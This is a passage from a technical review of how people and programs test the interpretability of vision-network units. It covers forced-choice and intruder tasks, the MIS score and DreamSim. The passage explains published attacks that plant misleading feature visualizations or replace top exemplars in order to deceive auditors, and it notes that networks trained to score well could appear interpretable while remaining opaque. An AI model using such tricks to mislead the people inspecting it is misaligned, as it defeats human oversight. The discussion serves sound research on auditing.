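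The results of Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest how an identification task could go wrong, although they did not run one. If the references and queries for neuron 221 all came from Quora, participants would look for questions about songs and probably do well, but if the queries came from Wikipedia instead, they would have little basis for choosing. A random direction might also score well within one collection, so it would be a useful control. Borowski and colleagues took both references and queries from ImageNet, so their 92% measures how well people can predict a unit's behaviour on ImageNet photographs. Medical scans or satellite pictures might activate the same units for other reasons.

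### When the references have nothing to do with the unit

References can also mislead when someone has tampered with the network. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose feature visualizations are unrelated to how the units behave on photographs.

Their first method adds a small circuit to an image classifier. Take a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. Add a detector $E$ that is 1 for natural images and 0 for the synthetic images that an optimizer produces. With a very large constant $k$, the circuit amounts to a new unit

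$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term vanishes and $A = F$. For a synthetic image, $E = 0$, so the second term vanishes and $A = D$. The unit responds to photographs of feathers, but an optimizer that tries to activate it draws a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer of Inception V1. They could swap the visualizations between units or make them show the Mona Lisa, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The small loss came from errors by the detector, which was right 99.49% of the time.

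A second method needs no detector. Feature visualizations activate units far more strongly than photographs do, as Borowski and colleagues had also found, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay at zero unless the activation is higher than any photograph can make it. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

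In a forced-choice task with these visualizations, participants would see donuts and have to choose between a feather and something else, such as a bowl of soup. They would score at chance, or below it if they chose the soup because it is food, like donuts. With photographs as references, they could do as well as before the tampering, so the low score would be due to the references.

Few people have a reason to tamper with a network in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary Inception V1. For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for two photographs of the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), for two photographs of different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and for a photograph and a visualization of the same class ($r_{\text{vis}}$). They then rescaled the last of these:

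$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

An $s$ of 1 means a cat visualization is as similar to a cat photograph as another cat photograph would be. An $s$ of 0 means it is no more similar than a photograph of an airplane would be. The value of $s$ was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. That is a fair conclusion about the path images take through the network, at least for output units and the 2017 method. The visualizations may still be useful to people, who chose correctly 82% of the time with them in the laboratory. For example, a drawing can help someone recognize cats even if the network processes the drawing in an unusual way.

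They also prove a more general result. Suppose someone knows the inputs that activate a unit most and least, and both activations. Guessing the midpoint for every other input gives an error of at most half the unit's range. For an arbitrary neural network, no method can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another network with the same two extremes that behaves differently in between. It is also impossible to guarantee a correct answer about whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

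### Are photographs any safer?

The logic of that proof also applies to photographs. Without further assumptions, nine photographs determine a unit's activation only on those nine images. However, the theorem is about the worst case. Real units often respond similarly to images that people find similar, and the high scores with photographs are evidence of this. An identification task is one way to measure how far this holds for a given unit.

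Tampering with a network can also change which photographs are shown as exemplars. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet to push the activations for each channel's top ten images towards zero while keeping the network's predictions the same. In the channels they display from one attacked layer, other photographs replaced all of the original top images, and the network's accuracy dropped by less than half a percentage point.

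The attack by Geirhos and colleagues left the unit's responses to photographs essentially unchanged, so the resulting visualizations are wrong about the unit. The attack by Nanfack and colleagues changed the responses themselves, so the new top photographs are the ones that activate the altered channel most. They can still mislead an auditor who takes them as a guide to everything else the channel does. A forced-choice test with queries from the top of the ranking would not reveal this, because its queries would come from the same altered ranking.

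In a network no one has tampered with, photographs are still the safer choice for predicting a unit's responses to photographs, though they have the weaknesses that the cat-and-car unit and neuron 221 illustrate. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form ideas about a unit, not to confirm them, and always combining the visualizations with other methods, including exemplars from a dataset.

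### Choosing and reporting a reference set

The 18 points between the smallest and largest sets of photographs are more than the ten points between photographs and visualizations in the first laboratory experiment. Scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the reference sets match. To make a match possible, a researcher has to report:

- the dataset, its size, and whether the queries come from it too;
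- the range of ranks or activations that the references come from;
- the number of strongly and weakly activating references;
- how the researcher reduced a channel's grid to one number, and whether this was before or after negative values became zero;
- whether all participants saw the same references.

Whether participants all see the same references affects how far a score generalizes. Borowski and colleagues divided the top photographs into bands by rank and gave each participant one from every band. Participants therefore saw different references of about equal strength, which made the result depend less on a few pictures but added variation between participants. If everyone sees the same nine photographs, a hundred answers can give a very precise score for those nine but little evidence about the score for another nine.

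Testing several reference sets per unit requires many answers. Forty answers give a rough score for one set, but splitting them across four sets leaves only ten each, too few to tell the sets apart. This matters less in a study of a whole network, because errors from individual sets partly cancel out in the average over many units. A claim about a single unit requires more answers and more than one set. It is better to draw the second set from a different cluster or dataset than to use the next nine photographs in the ranking, which will probably show the same kind of object as the first nine.

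## How strongly the query images activate the unit

With the same references, the cat-and-car unit scored either close to 100% or 77%, depending on where in the ranking the queries came from. Most forced-choice experiments take one query from the very top and one from the very bottom, which makes the test as easy as it can be. The strong query ranks just below the strong references, so it tends to show the same kind of thing, and the weak query tends to resemble the weak references for the same reason. The two queries' activations are also about as far apart as the dataset allows, so a rough idea of what the unit responds to is often enough to tell which query is which.

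### What the two ends leave out

A unit also influences the network's output on the images between these extremes. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much. They set the channels of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) changed on each image in a set of 50,000. Let $I(x)$ be the channel's impact on image $x$, and sort the $N$ images from the strongest activation to the weakest. The top fraction $\beta$ of the images then accounts for this share of the channel's total impact:

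$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i \le \beta N} |I(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i \le N} |I(x_{(i)})|}.$$

On average, the top 15 images accounted for 0.26% of a channel's impact and the top 100 for 1.5%. The top tenth of the dataset accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Each of the top 15 images mattered almost nine times as much as an average image, so it makes sense to look at them first, but they are too few to account for much of the total. The measure probably understates their share somewhat, because it sums absolute changes, including small accidental ones on thousands of other images. Even so, a test that uses only extreme queries leaves out most of the range in which the channel affects the output.

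### The 2023 protocol

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reports the main human experiment with less extreme queries. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel first ran the easy version on nine image networks, and participants scored around 80% on each with natural exemplars. They then made the task harder for two of the networks.

The researchers tested 84 units per network. They chose each unit by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it, because later layers usually have more units and would otherwise have dominated the sample. For each unit, they ranked the ImageNet training images by activation and prepared 20 trials. The 180 strongest images served as references and the next 20 as strong queries. Each trial used one reference from each of nine rank bands, as in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. They chose each trial's nine weak references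 and weak query the same way from the bottom of the ranking. In a separate condition, feature visualizations replaced the reference photographs, but the queries were still photographs.

The participants were workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They had to live in one of six English-speaking countries and have at least 2,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate. After at least five practice trials, each person completed 40 real trials and five catch trials with obvious answers. Confidence ratings and feedback worked as in the laboratory. Nobody saw the same unit twice. The researchers excluded anyone who:

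- needed too many attempts to pass the practice trials;
- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions;
- got fewer than four of the five catch trials right;
- finished in under 135 seconds or took more than 2,500;
- chose the upper or the lower image in more than 90% of trials;
- had already taken part.

They kept recruiting until 63 people had passed these checks for each network and kind of reference. That gave 2,520 answers, or 30 per unit from 30 different people. They chose these numbers using a pilot study with members of their own lab and a calculation of how many units they would need to detect a ten-percentage-point difference between two networks.

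*ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), a public dataset, contains the responses from all 133,310 trials, with the choice, confidence rating and reaction time for each answer. The scores use only the 76,000 trials that passed the checks, so they describe experienced, attentive people. Casual viewers would probably do worse.

### Moving the queries towards the middle

The harder versions used ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50, a network with the same architecture but trained on 400 million images from the web. The references stayed at the extremes, while the queries moved inwards:

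| Difficulty | Position of the strong query | Training images that activate the unit more | Gap between the queries, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | just below the references | about 190 | 7.2 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 12,800 | 4.7 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 64,000 | 3.3 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 192,000 | 2.1 |

The last column illustrates the case where the unit's activations follow a normal distribution and the weak query moves inwards by the same amount as the strong one.

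Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel describe the medium level as only slightly more difficult than the easy one. The difference is small in percentiles, with the strong query dropping from about the 99.98th to the 99th, but about 12,800 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images lie above the 99th percentile, as many as in ten of its 1,000 categories. The easy queries of 2023 were also more extreme than those of Borowski and colleagues, whose strong queries came from around rank 100 of 50,000 photographs, equivalent to around rank 2,600 in ImageNet's training set.

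With natural exemplars, people were right 83% of the time on ResNet-50 in the easy version, a figure Colin and colleagues quote. The 2023 paper plots the accuracies for the harder levels without stating them, but describes the drop at the medium level as "drastic". For both networks, accuracy continued to fall as the queries' activations moved closer to the middle of the range. With feature visualizations, accuracy was fairly low in the easy version and close to chance at the medium level, so the visualizations gave people almost no help in recognizing photographs that activate a unit more strongly than 99% of the dataset does.

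Because of an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units in this comparison were the same at every level. Accuracy fell just as rapidly for those 63 alone.

They also compared the levels unit by unit. Nearly every unit did best in the easy version and worst in the hard one, but a unit's easy score was a poor predictor of how much its accuracy would drop. Two units that both score 95% with extreme queries can therefore be very different. One may respond to stripes of every strength, so people can still recognize what activates it at the 95th percentile, while the other may make sense only at its highest activations. However, scores based on 30 answers are noisy. If a unit's true accuracy is 83% in one version and 70% in another, the measured drop has a standard error of about 11 points, which could hide a modest relationship between easy scores and drops.

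Accuracy also declines when a program does the task, so tired or confused participants can't be the whole explanation. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, had a program choose the query most similar to one of the unit's top nine images, measuring similarity by colour, visual structure or category label. With all three measures, accuracy fell as the queries became less extreme, both for the neurons of one layer and for other directions in the same layer.

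### The distance between the two activations

Some decline is to be expected even if people understand the unit equally well over its whole range, because the two activations get closer together. Suppose that a participant can estimate the difference between the two activations, but with a random error of standard deviation $s$. If the true difference is $d$, the probability of a correct answer is

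$$p = \Phi(d / s),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 83% at the easy level, where $d = 7.2$, implies that $s$ is about 7.6. With the same $s$, accuracy would be 73% at the medium level, 67% at the hard level and 61% at the very hard level. This imaginary participant understands moderate activations exactly as well as extreme ones and still loses 22 points.

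These numbers depend on activations being normally distributed, and they are not fitted to the results. But they show that a lower score does not by itself mean that people have the wrong idea of what the unit does at moderate activations. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could move one query at a time. For example, pairing a query from the 99th percentile with one from the very bottom would keep most of the distance. If accuracy still fell sharply, the more likely explanation would be that images at the 99th percentile don't show what the references show.

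### Queries with similar content

Two queries can be hard to tell apart even when their activations differ greatly. In the easy version, the strong and weak queries usually differ in subject, colour and setting, so the participant needs to notice only one difference that matches the references. If both queries show dogs on grass, most of these cues disappear.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports a test of this kind with 50 randomly chosen units from one layer of Inception V1. For each unit, the researchers chose as the target a piece of a photograph that activates the unit strongly but that the network represents very differently from the unit's top exemplar. They looked for two queries that the network represents as about equally similar to the target, one that activates the unit strongly and one that does not activate it at all. Participants saw either the top exemplar, or an altered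 version of the target that exaggerated whatever activated the unit, or no reference.

Participants were right 50.3% of the time without a reference, 55.9% with the top exemplar and 58.4% with the altered target. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, participants were right 73% of the time with a single strongly activating photograph. One reason for the difference is probably that the two queries here had matched content. Participants in the occlusion task also chose between queries with nearly the same content, and did much worse than with two different photographs. Another reason is that the researchers deliberately chose targets unlike the top exemplar, which made the exemplar a poor guide to the queries.

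Queries with similar content test more precisely what someone has learned. For example, a test-taker who mistakes the stripe unit for an animal detector will have to guess between a zebra and a brown horse. Researchers therefore have two separate choices to make: how far apart the queries are in activation, and how similar their content is. A single difficulty level based on percentiles directly controls only the distance. It also affects content indirectly, since the strong query may resemble the references less as it moves toward the middle of the activation range.

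### Is the harder test fair?

A unit might respond to different features at extreme and moderate activations. The top-ranked reference images would then not help identify a query image from the 95th percentile, and a low score would not mean the unit is hard to understand.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel raise this objection themselves. They argue that it would apply if the distribution of a unit's activations had several peaks, including small but pronounced ones at the end, and each peak corresponded to a different behaviour. They plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen units and found that each distribution had a single peak and declined smoothly on either side. They therefore expect a unit to behave similarly for the easy and the harder queries, since both belong to the same peak.

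The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, another name for Inception V1, and not from either of the networks in the difficulty experiment. Even if ResNet-50's units have the same smooth distributions, though, the reply doesn't rule out several meanings. A histogram counts how many images produce each activation without recording what they show. Let $g(a)$ be the density of images at activation $a$, and let $w(a)$ be the fraction of them that show cats. Then

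$$g(a) = w(a)\,g(a) + \big(1 - w(a)\big)\,g(a)$$

for any $w$ whatsoever. The images could change from nearly all cats at the top to nearly all cars further down without any change in the shape of $g$.

The cat-and-car unit's activations, for example, are centred on 8 for cats and 6 for cars. These centres are two standard deviations apart, the largest distance at which two normal distributions of equal size and spread still form a single peak, which here is at 7. The 99th percentile of the 50,000 photographs is also at 7, and cats and cars are equally common there. At the medium level, a participant who has seen nine cats would recognize the cats and guess on the cars, for an expected score of 75%. At the 95th percentile, the photographs show neither cats nor cars and barely activate the unit, so the participant would have to guess every time.

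Performance falls to chance because a percentile gives an image's rank, not how strongly it activates the unit. If a unit responds to something that appears in fewer than 5% of images, the "strong" query at the 95th percentile won't contain it. The unit can therefore fail the hard test even if it has a single, clear meaning. A researcher could avoid this by choosing queries at fixed fractions of the unit's maximum activation, such as a half or a quarter.

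Real units can also respond to different things at different activation levels. Oikarinen and Weng show two channels from the last stage of ResNet-50, one of the two networks in the difficulty experiment. One responds mainly to birds, but the type of bird varies with the activation level. The other responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. If the references showed skiers and the strong query showed a dog, a participant would have little reason to choose the dog. Two examples are too few to establish how common this is, but Haider and colleagues found a related pattern in language models, where different topics often fell in different parts of a neuron's activation range.

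So the objection is valid, but it doesn't undermine all of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's conclusions. The low scores support their claim that people who have studied a unit's top exemplars have only a limited understanding of its overall behaviour, whether the unit changes its meaning, responds too rarely or is unclear at moderate activations. But people might be able to understand the moderate activations if they saw better references.

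Moving the references along with the queries would test this. In a trial at the 95th percentile, the nine strong references would also come from around the 95th percentile. If people then recognized the dogs, the choice of references would explain the original low score. If they still did badly, even with a weak query from the very bottom of the ranking, that would be much better evidence that the unit's moderate activations follow no pattern people can see.

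## Letting an image-similarity model take the test

Every change to the references or queries of a forced-choice test requires new human answers, which are expensive. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* estimates that testing every unit in GoogLeNet once would cost about $25,000, because the network has roughly 7,000 units and 30 answers for each makes more than 200,000. The study itself cost at least $12,000 and covered only 767 units in nine networks.

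A participant in this test mostly compares pictures, which a program can do too. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participant with an image-similarity model, a program that scores how alike two images are. Their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) estimates how often people would choose the right query for a unit. Scoring a whole network takes less than an hour on average on one graphics processor, and they scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Human answers for that many units would cost about $250 million at the rate estimated for GoogLeNet, though Zimmermann and colleagues put the cost at over $1 billion.

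### Earlier attempts

The first attempts to predict human scores used a unit's pattern of activation rather than comparisons between images. *Scale Alone* reports two hypotheses, that units might be easier to understand if they activate in one clearly defined spot of an image rather than spread out across it, or if they activate only rarely. Neither property reliably predicted how well people did.

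Klindt and colleagues used a program that picks the query image most similar to any one of a unit's top nine exemplars. It measures similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in an older image classifier. They compared the program's choices with human choices for ResNet-50. Agreement reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.71 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) in the early layers but was worse in later layers. One likely reason is that LPIPS mostly captures colours and textures, while later units tend to respond to more complex things.

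The program also answered nearly every query correctly for many units, so its accuracy could not be used to rank them. Klindt and colleagues therefore preferred to use the average similarity among a unit's top five images, which requires no queries. This index takes less computation, and its scores vary more across units. But it only measures how alike the exemplars are, and leaves out the part of the test in which someone has to predict a new case.

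### From similarities to a score

The MIS keeps the queries and also uses the weakly activating references, which Klindt and colleagues' program did not use. Each trial has nine strong references $E^+$, nine weak references $E^-$, a strong query $q^+$ and a weak query $q^-$, chosen from the ranking in the same way as for the human participants in 2023.

The program first measures the similarity $f$ between a query and each reference in a set, and takes the mean:

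$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{9} \sum_{e \in E} f(q, e).$$

Next, it calculates how much more each query resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-).$$

The subtraction is needed because some photographs resemble almost everything. If a query's similarity to each of the 18 references rose by 0.1, its $\Delta$ would stay the same.

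The program prefers the right query if $\Delta_+$ is greater than $\Delta_-$. To express how clear the preference is, a sigmoid function turns the gap into a probability of a correct answer:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of zero gives 0.5, the same as guessing, and a negative gap gives less than 0.5. The unit's MIS is the mean of $p$ over 20 trials with different queries and references:

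$$\mathrm{MIS} = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i.$$

### DreamSim

Zimmermann and colleagues use DreamSim, a similarity model from Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), as $f$. Older measures such as LPIPS compare pixels and small patches, and can miss a shared layout, pose or subject. Networks trained on large image collections capture more of this, but even the results of a good one, DINO, differed from human judgments about 10% of the time in the data that Fu and colleagues collected.

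Those judgments concern sets of three synthetic images. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced all three from the same short prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category name. The images therefore show the same kind of thing but differ in details such as pose, perspective, colour or the number of items. Crowd workers chose which of two images was more similar to the third, the reference. Fu and colleagues started with 100,000 triplets and ran ten rounds of voting, dropping a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed. The remaining 20,019, each with at least six unanimous votes, make up the NIGHTS dataset.

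DreamSim joins the outputs of three existing networks (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP) into one long vector per image. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Fu and colleagues then adjusted the networks slightly, training about 0.67% as many parameters as each contains, to minimize the loss

$$L = \max(0,\; 0.05 - (d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{chosen}})),$$

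where $d$ is one minus the cosine. The loss reaches zero once the image people chose is closer to the reference than the other one by at least 0.05. After training, DreamSim agreed with people on 96.16% of the NIGHTS judgments.

Fu and colleagues also removed parts of the images to find out what DreamSim relies on. Removing the foreground reduced its accuracy more than removing the background. Colour, shading and structure mattered too, but flipping the reference image made little difference.

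### The constant, and one trial in numbers

The constant $\alpha$ sets how large the gap must be for $p$ to get close to 1. Zimmermann and colleagues chose it using a random 5% of the units with human scores, or about 38 units, so that the machine scores would cover roughly the same range as the human ones. It is the only number they fitted to the human answers, which makes overfitting unlikely. Changing $\alpha$ stretches or compresses the scores but never changes which query the program picks.

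The reported value is 0.16, which cannot be a multiplier, although the formula treats it as one. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so $\Delta_+ - \Delta_-$ is at most 4, and $p$ could never exceed $\sigma(0.64) \approx 0.65$. Yet some groups of units in the same paper have an average MIS of 0.99. An earlier version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, has the same formula and value. The program most likely divides by 0.16, which is how machine learning researchers usually apply such a constant, called a temperature. Neither version states this, but it fits the reported scores, since a gap of 0.74 would then give 0.99.

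Take the stripe unit again, with the awning as the strong query and the pebble beach as the weak one. Suppose that the awning's similarity is 0.61 to the deck chair, 0.48 to the barber's pole, 0.30 to the zebra, 0.27 to the tiger, and 0.44, 0.42, 0.38, 0.35 and 0.35 to the other five strong references. The mean is 0.40. With invented values for the other comparisons, the trial looks like this:

| Query | Mean similarity to strong references | Mean similarity to weak references | Difference |
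|---|---|---|---|
| Awning | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Pebble beach | 0.22 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

The gap is 0.15 − (−0.10) = 0.25, so $p = \sigma(0.25 / 0.16) = 0.83$. Multiplying by 0.16 instead of dividing would have given 0.51, barely better than guessing, even though the trial isn't particularly close.

A human score counts right answers, while the MIS averages probabilities. If the gap were only 0.05 in all 20 trials, the program would pick the right query every time, but the unit would score 0.58. The MIS can therefore still separate units on which Klindt and colleagues' program would get everything right.

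Taking the mean over the references also has a less obvious effect. If every image's vector is scaled to length one, the mean similarity to a set is just the dot product with the set's average vector. Writing $m^+$ and $m^-$ for the two averages, and $\hat{q}^+$ and $\hat{q}^-$ for the vectors of the queries, the whole comparison reduces to

$$\Delta_+ - \Delta_- = (\hat{q}^+ - \hat{q}^-) \cdot (m^+ - m^-).$$

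So the program compares the queries with an average reference rather than any actual photograph. In the cat-and-car example, say a cat query has a similarity of 0.6 to other cats and 0.2 to everything else, while the weak query has a similarity of 0.2 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones. With nine cats as strong references, $p$ is 0.96. With five cats and four cars, it falls to 0.88, because the cars lower the cat query's average similarity to the strong references. Klindt and colleagues' rule would give the same answer in both cases, since it needs only one good match. A person who noticed both groups would probably also do equally well in both cases. Variety among the references may therefore lower the MIS more than it would lower a careful participant's score.

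### Agreement with human scores

Across the units of *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability*, the MIS and the human scores have a correlation of 0.80. Even a perfect measure would fall short of 1, because each human score is based on only about 30 answers. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated the ceiling by treating each unit's human score as the true probability of a correct answer and simulating new sets of answers 1,000 times. The result was 0.82, so most of the remaining disagreement could be noise in the human data. Showing that a new similarity measure is better would therefore require more human answers.

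The earlier version of the paper averages out the noise in the same data by sorting the units by MIS into 20 groups of equal size. The average human score of a group has a correlation of 0.99 with the group's MIS, though the prediction for a single unit can still be quite inaccurate.

Averaged over whole networks, the correlation is 0.98, but this is probably a weaker result than the 0.80. The comparison has 14 points for nine networks because *Scale Alone* tested two of them in several settings. People did about equally well on all nine in the easy version, so much of the spread between the points probably comes from the harder versions, which use less extreme queries and on which a fairly crude program could also do worse.

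The best evidence comes from a new experiment in which Zimmermann and colleagues made their predictions before collecting human data. They computed the MIS of every unit in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that people had not yet tested. From each network they took the 42 units with the highest scores, which averaged 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They then tested 236 people on these units through Amazon Mechanical Turk, using the 2023 procedure.

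People did best on the units the MIS had predicted to be easiest and worst on those predicted to be hardest, with the randomly chosen units from the earlier study in between. Both differences were significant in both networks. The human scores were also close to the predicted values. On the new data, the correlation between individual units' MIS and human scores was 0.85. Sampling only extremes tends to inflate a correlation, so this does not show that the MIS works better on new units than on old ones.

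Picking extremes does make the experiment demanding in another way. If the MIS had rated even a few dozen of GoogLeNet's 7,000 units near 1 when people found them baffling, those units would have ended up in the top 42, which evidently didn't happen.

### Other similarity measures, references and numbers of trials

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison with two older similarity measures: LPIPS, and DISTS, which is designed to compare both structure and texture.

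| Similarity measure | Correlation with human scores, per unit | Correlation, averaged over networks |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | about 0.5 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The last column barely changes, which supports the suspicion that the human averages are easy to predict. A measure that is mediocre at judging single units can match them as well as DreamSim does. But the choice of measure matters a great deal for finding out which units of a network are interpretable.

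The method also works with feature visualizations as references, with a correlation of 0.95 across networks using the same constant. There is no corresponding figure for single units, so it is unclear whether DreamSim can judge which synthetic images help people.

The number of trials affects the score in two ways. More trials average out luck, but they also change which images are used. With 20 trials, the strong queries are the images ranked 181st to 200th, but with a single trial, the strong query would be the image ranked tenth. Zimmermann and colleagues tested both effects on GoogLeNet. They first built 20 trials and computed the score from only the first few, then built a new set of trials for each number tested. In both cases, the score approached its 20-trial value as the number of trials grew, but more slowly when the images changed too. The score was bound to reach that value because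 it was being compared with the 20-trial score, so the experiment shows how quickly the score settles but doesn't show whether 20 trials give the right value.

### What the program can miss

DreamSim represents a whole image with one vector, and foreground objects strongly influence that vector. Suppose a unit responds to a small metal buckle, and its exemplars show a handbag, a dog collar, a sandal and a horse's bridle. A patient person may spot the buckles, but DreamSim would give the four images quite different vectors, so the MIS could be near 0.5 for a unit that people understand. A unit that responds to something abstract, such as objects arranged in a row, could have the same problem, though DreamSim's training did include variations in layout and number.

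One could crop each image around the place where it activates the unit most. Colin and colleagues did this for a different automated measure, which compares people's written descriptions with exemplars. They cropped each exemplar to 96 by 96 pixels around its peak activation, and got much the same results with full images. This is mildly reassuring, but judging whether a description fits the pictures may not require the same precision as the identification task.

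DreamSim may also have been trained on the wrong kind of similarity. Its training dataset, NIGHTS, contains people's instinctive judgments of images from the same category and excludes every case on which they disagreed. In an identification task, the exemplars often come from different categories, and finding what they share can take some thought. Colin and colleagues found that, across six vision models, agreement with the NIGHTS judgments did not predict how well people could point to the part of a new image that activates a latent (a correlation of −0.41, p = 0.42). Agreement with people about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, did predict it (0.84, p = 0.036). This evidence is indirect, because it concerns the networks people were trying to understand rather than the model that takes the test, and six networks is a very small sample. DreamSim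 also has considerable knowledge of categories from the networks it is built on.

Because DreamSim contains CLIP, it may pick up on whatever CLIP's units respond to, including properties that people don't notice. The MIS would then overestimate how interpretable CLIP and related networks are. The human data include two CLIP-trained networks, which helps guard against a large bias of this kind, but not for newer networks that nobody has tested on people.

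The program shares other weaknesses with human participants. Its formula gives the weak references as much weight as the strong ones, so it can succeed by elimination, a flaw that Colin and colleagues criticize in the original task. It can also choose the right dog photograph without any information about whether the unit responds to the dog or to its eyes.

### Training a network to score well

Zimmermann and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually train networks to have a high MIS. This would require a smooth approximation of the score, because training works by small adjustments and the MIS depends on which images are at the ends of a ranking. They also warn that a network could score very well while its workings remain obscure, which would be a safety risk if people took the score as proof that they understood the network.

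The formula suggests how this could happen, since the MIS is highest when a unit's strongest images all look alike, its weakest images all look alike, and the two groups look different. A unit can score highly by responding most strongly to blue underwater scenes and most weakly to red flowers, whether or not that distinction helps the network. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scores above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour.

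The score also depends on only 400 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, 200 from each end of the ranking. Training could make those 400 easier to interpret while leaving the unit's responses to all the others as confusing as before. The attack by Nanfack and colleagues replaced the top images of AlexNet's channels while barely reducing its accuracy, which suggests that networks are flexible enough for this to happen.

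Using less extreme queries would make such a trick harder, and the program can easily run the test at any level of difficulty. But training could still exploit DreamSim's mistakes, such as its preference for matching foregrounds. The 236-person experiment provides some protection against these mistakes for networks that were not trained to score well. For a network that was, researchers would need to collect new human answers after the training, on the units with the highest scores.

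## Finding the intruder among several examples

In a forced-choice trial, the labelled references let the test-taker answer by elimination. An intruder trial has no labelled references, so the test-taker has to find the intruder by working out what the other examples share.

### Word intrusion

The format comes from research on topic models, programs that find recurring themes in a large collection of texts. Each topic assigns a probability to every word, so a topic with high probabilities for "gallery", "museum" and "painting" is presumably about art. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether such topics make sense to people. They took the five most probable words of a topic, added an intruder and shuffled the six. Most people quickly find the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess in "car, teacher, platypus, agile,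 blue, Zaire", with a one-in-six chance of being right.

The intruder had to have a low probability in the topic, so that it was unlikely to belong with the other words. It also had to have a high probability in some other topic, which excluded rare words that people could pick out just for being unusual.

Eight people answered each question. They did worst on topics from the type of topic model that was generally best at predicting unseen text. Chang and colleagues suggest that this result reflects the test as well as the topics. This type of model finds related topics, so the intruder may come from a neighbouring topic and fit in quite well.

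The score can mislead, as it did for a topic in the study whose top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, but it was a genuine member of the topic, so the topic scored close to zero even though the other four words obviously belong together. A score far below chance means that people saw a pattern and one of the genuine examples didn't fit it.

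*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi et al., 2017) applied the test to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. It used an early kind of sparse autoencoder to turn 300-number embeddings from GloVe and word2vec, two popular sets, into lists of 1,000 numbers, most of them zero. Each position in a list is a unit, and its exemplars are the words with the highest numbers at that position. One original GloVe unit had the top words "robes, tito, aviation, backward, dioceses", while one of the new units had "wireless, telephone, cellular, cable, broadband".

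Each question contained a unit's top four words and one intruder from the bottom half of its ranking. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. On 300 units per set, the majority found the intruder 23% of the time for GloVe and 26% for word2vec, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. For the sparse versions, it found the intruder 68% and 75% of the time, respectively. Majority voting raises these scores somewhat. If each person were right 60% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other four words, the majority would be right 72% of the time. But a vote among people who are guessing is right only 20% of the time, so voting alone doesn't explain the improvement over the original embeddings.

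### From words to passages

The same test also applies to the SAE latents of a language model. In most earlier evaluations, a language model first wrote an explanation of each latent, so a bad score could be due to a bad explanation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed this step. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell the inputs that activate it from those that don't, even if no one can put the difference into words.

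They trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and built each trial as follows:

1. Pick one of the ten activation deciles at random, and draw four passages from it that activate the latent.
2. Draw an intruder from passages that activate other latents but not this one.
3. Cut all five to 32 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.
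4. Highlight the tokens that activate the latent. In the intruder, highlight about the same number of tokens at random.
5. Show the five passages as a numbered list, and have a person or a language model give the number of the intruder.

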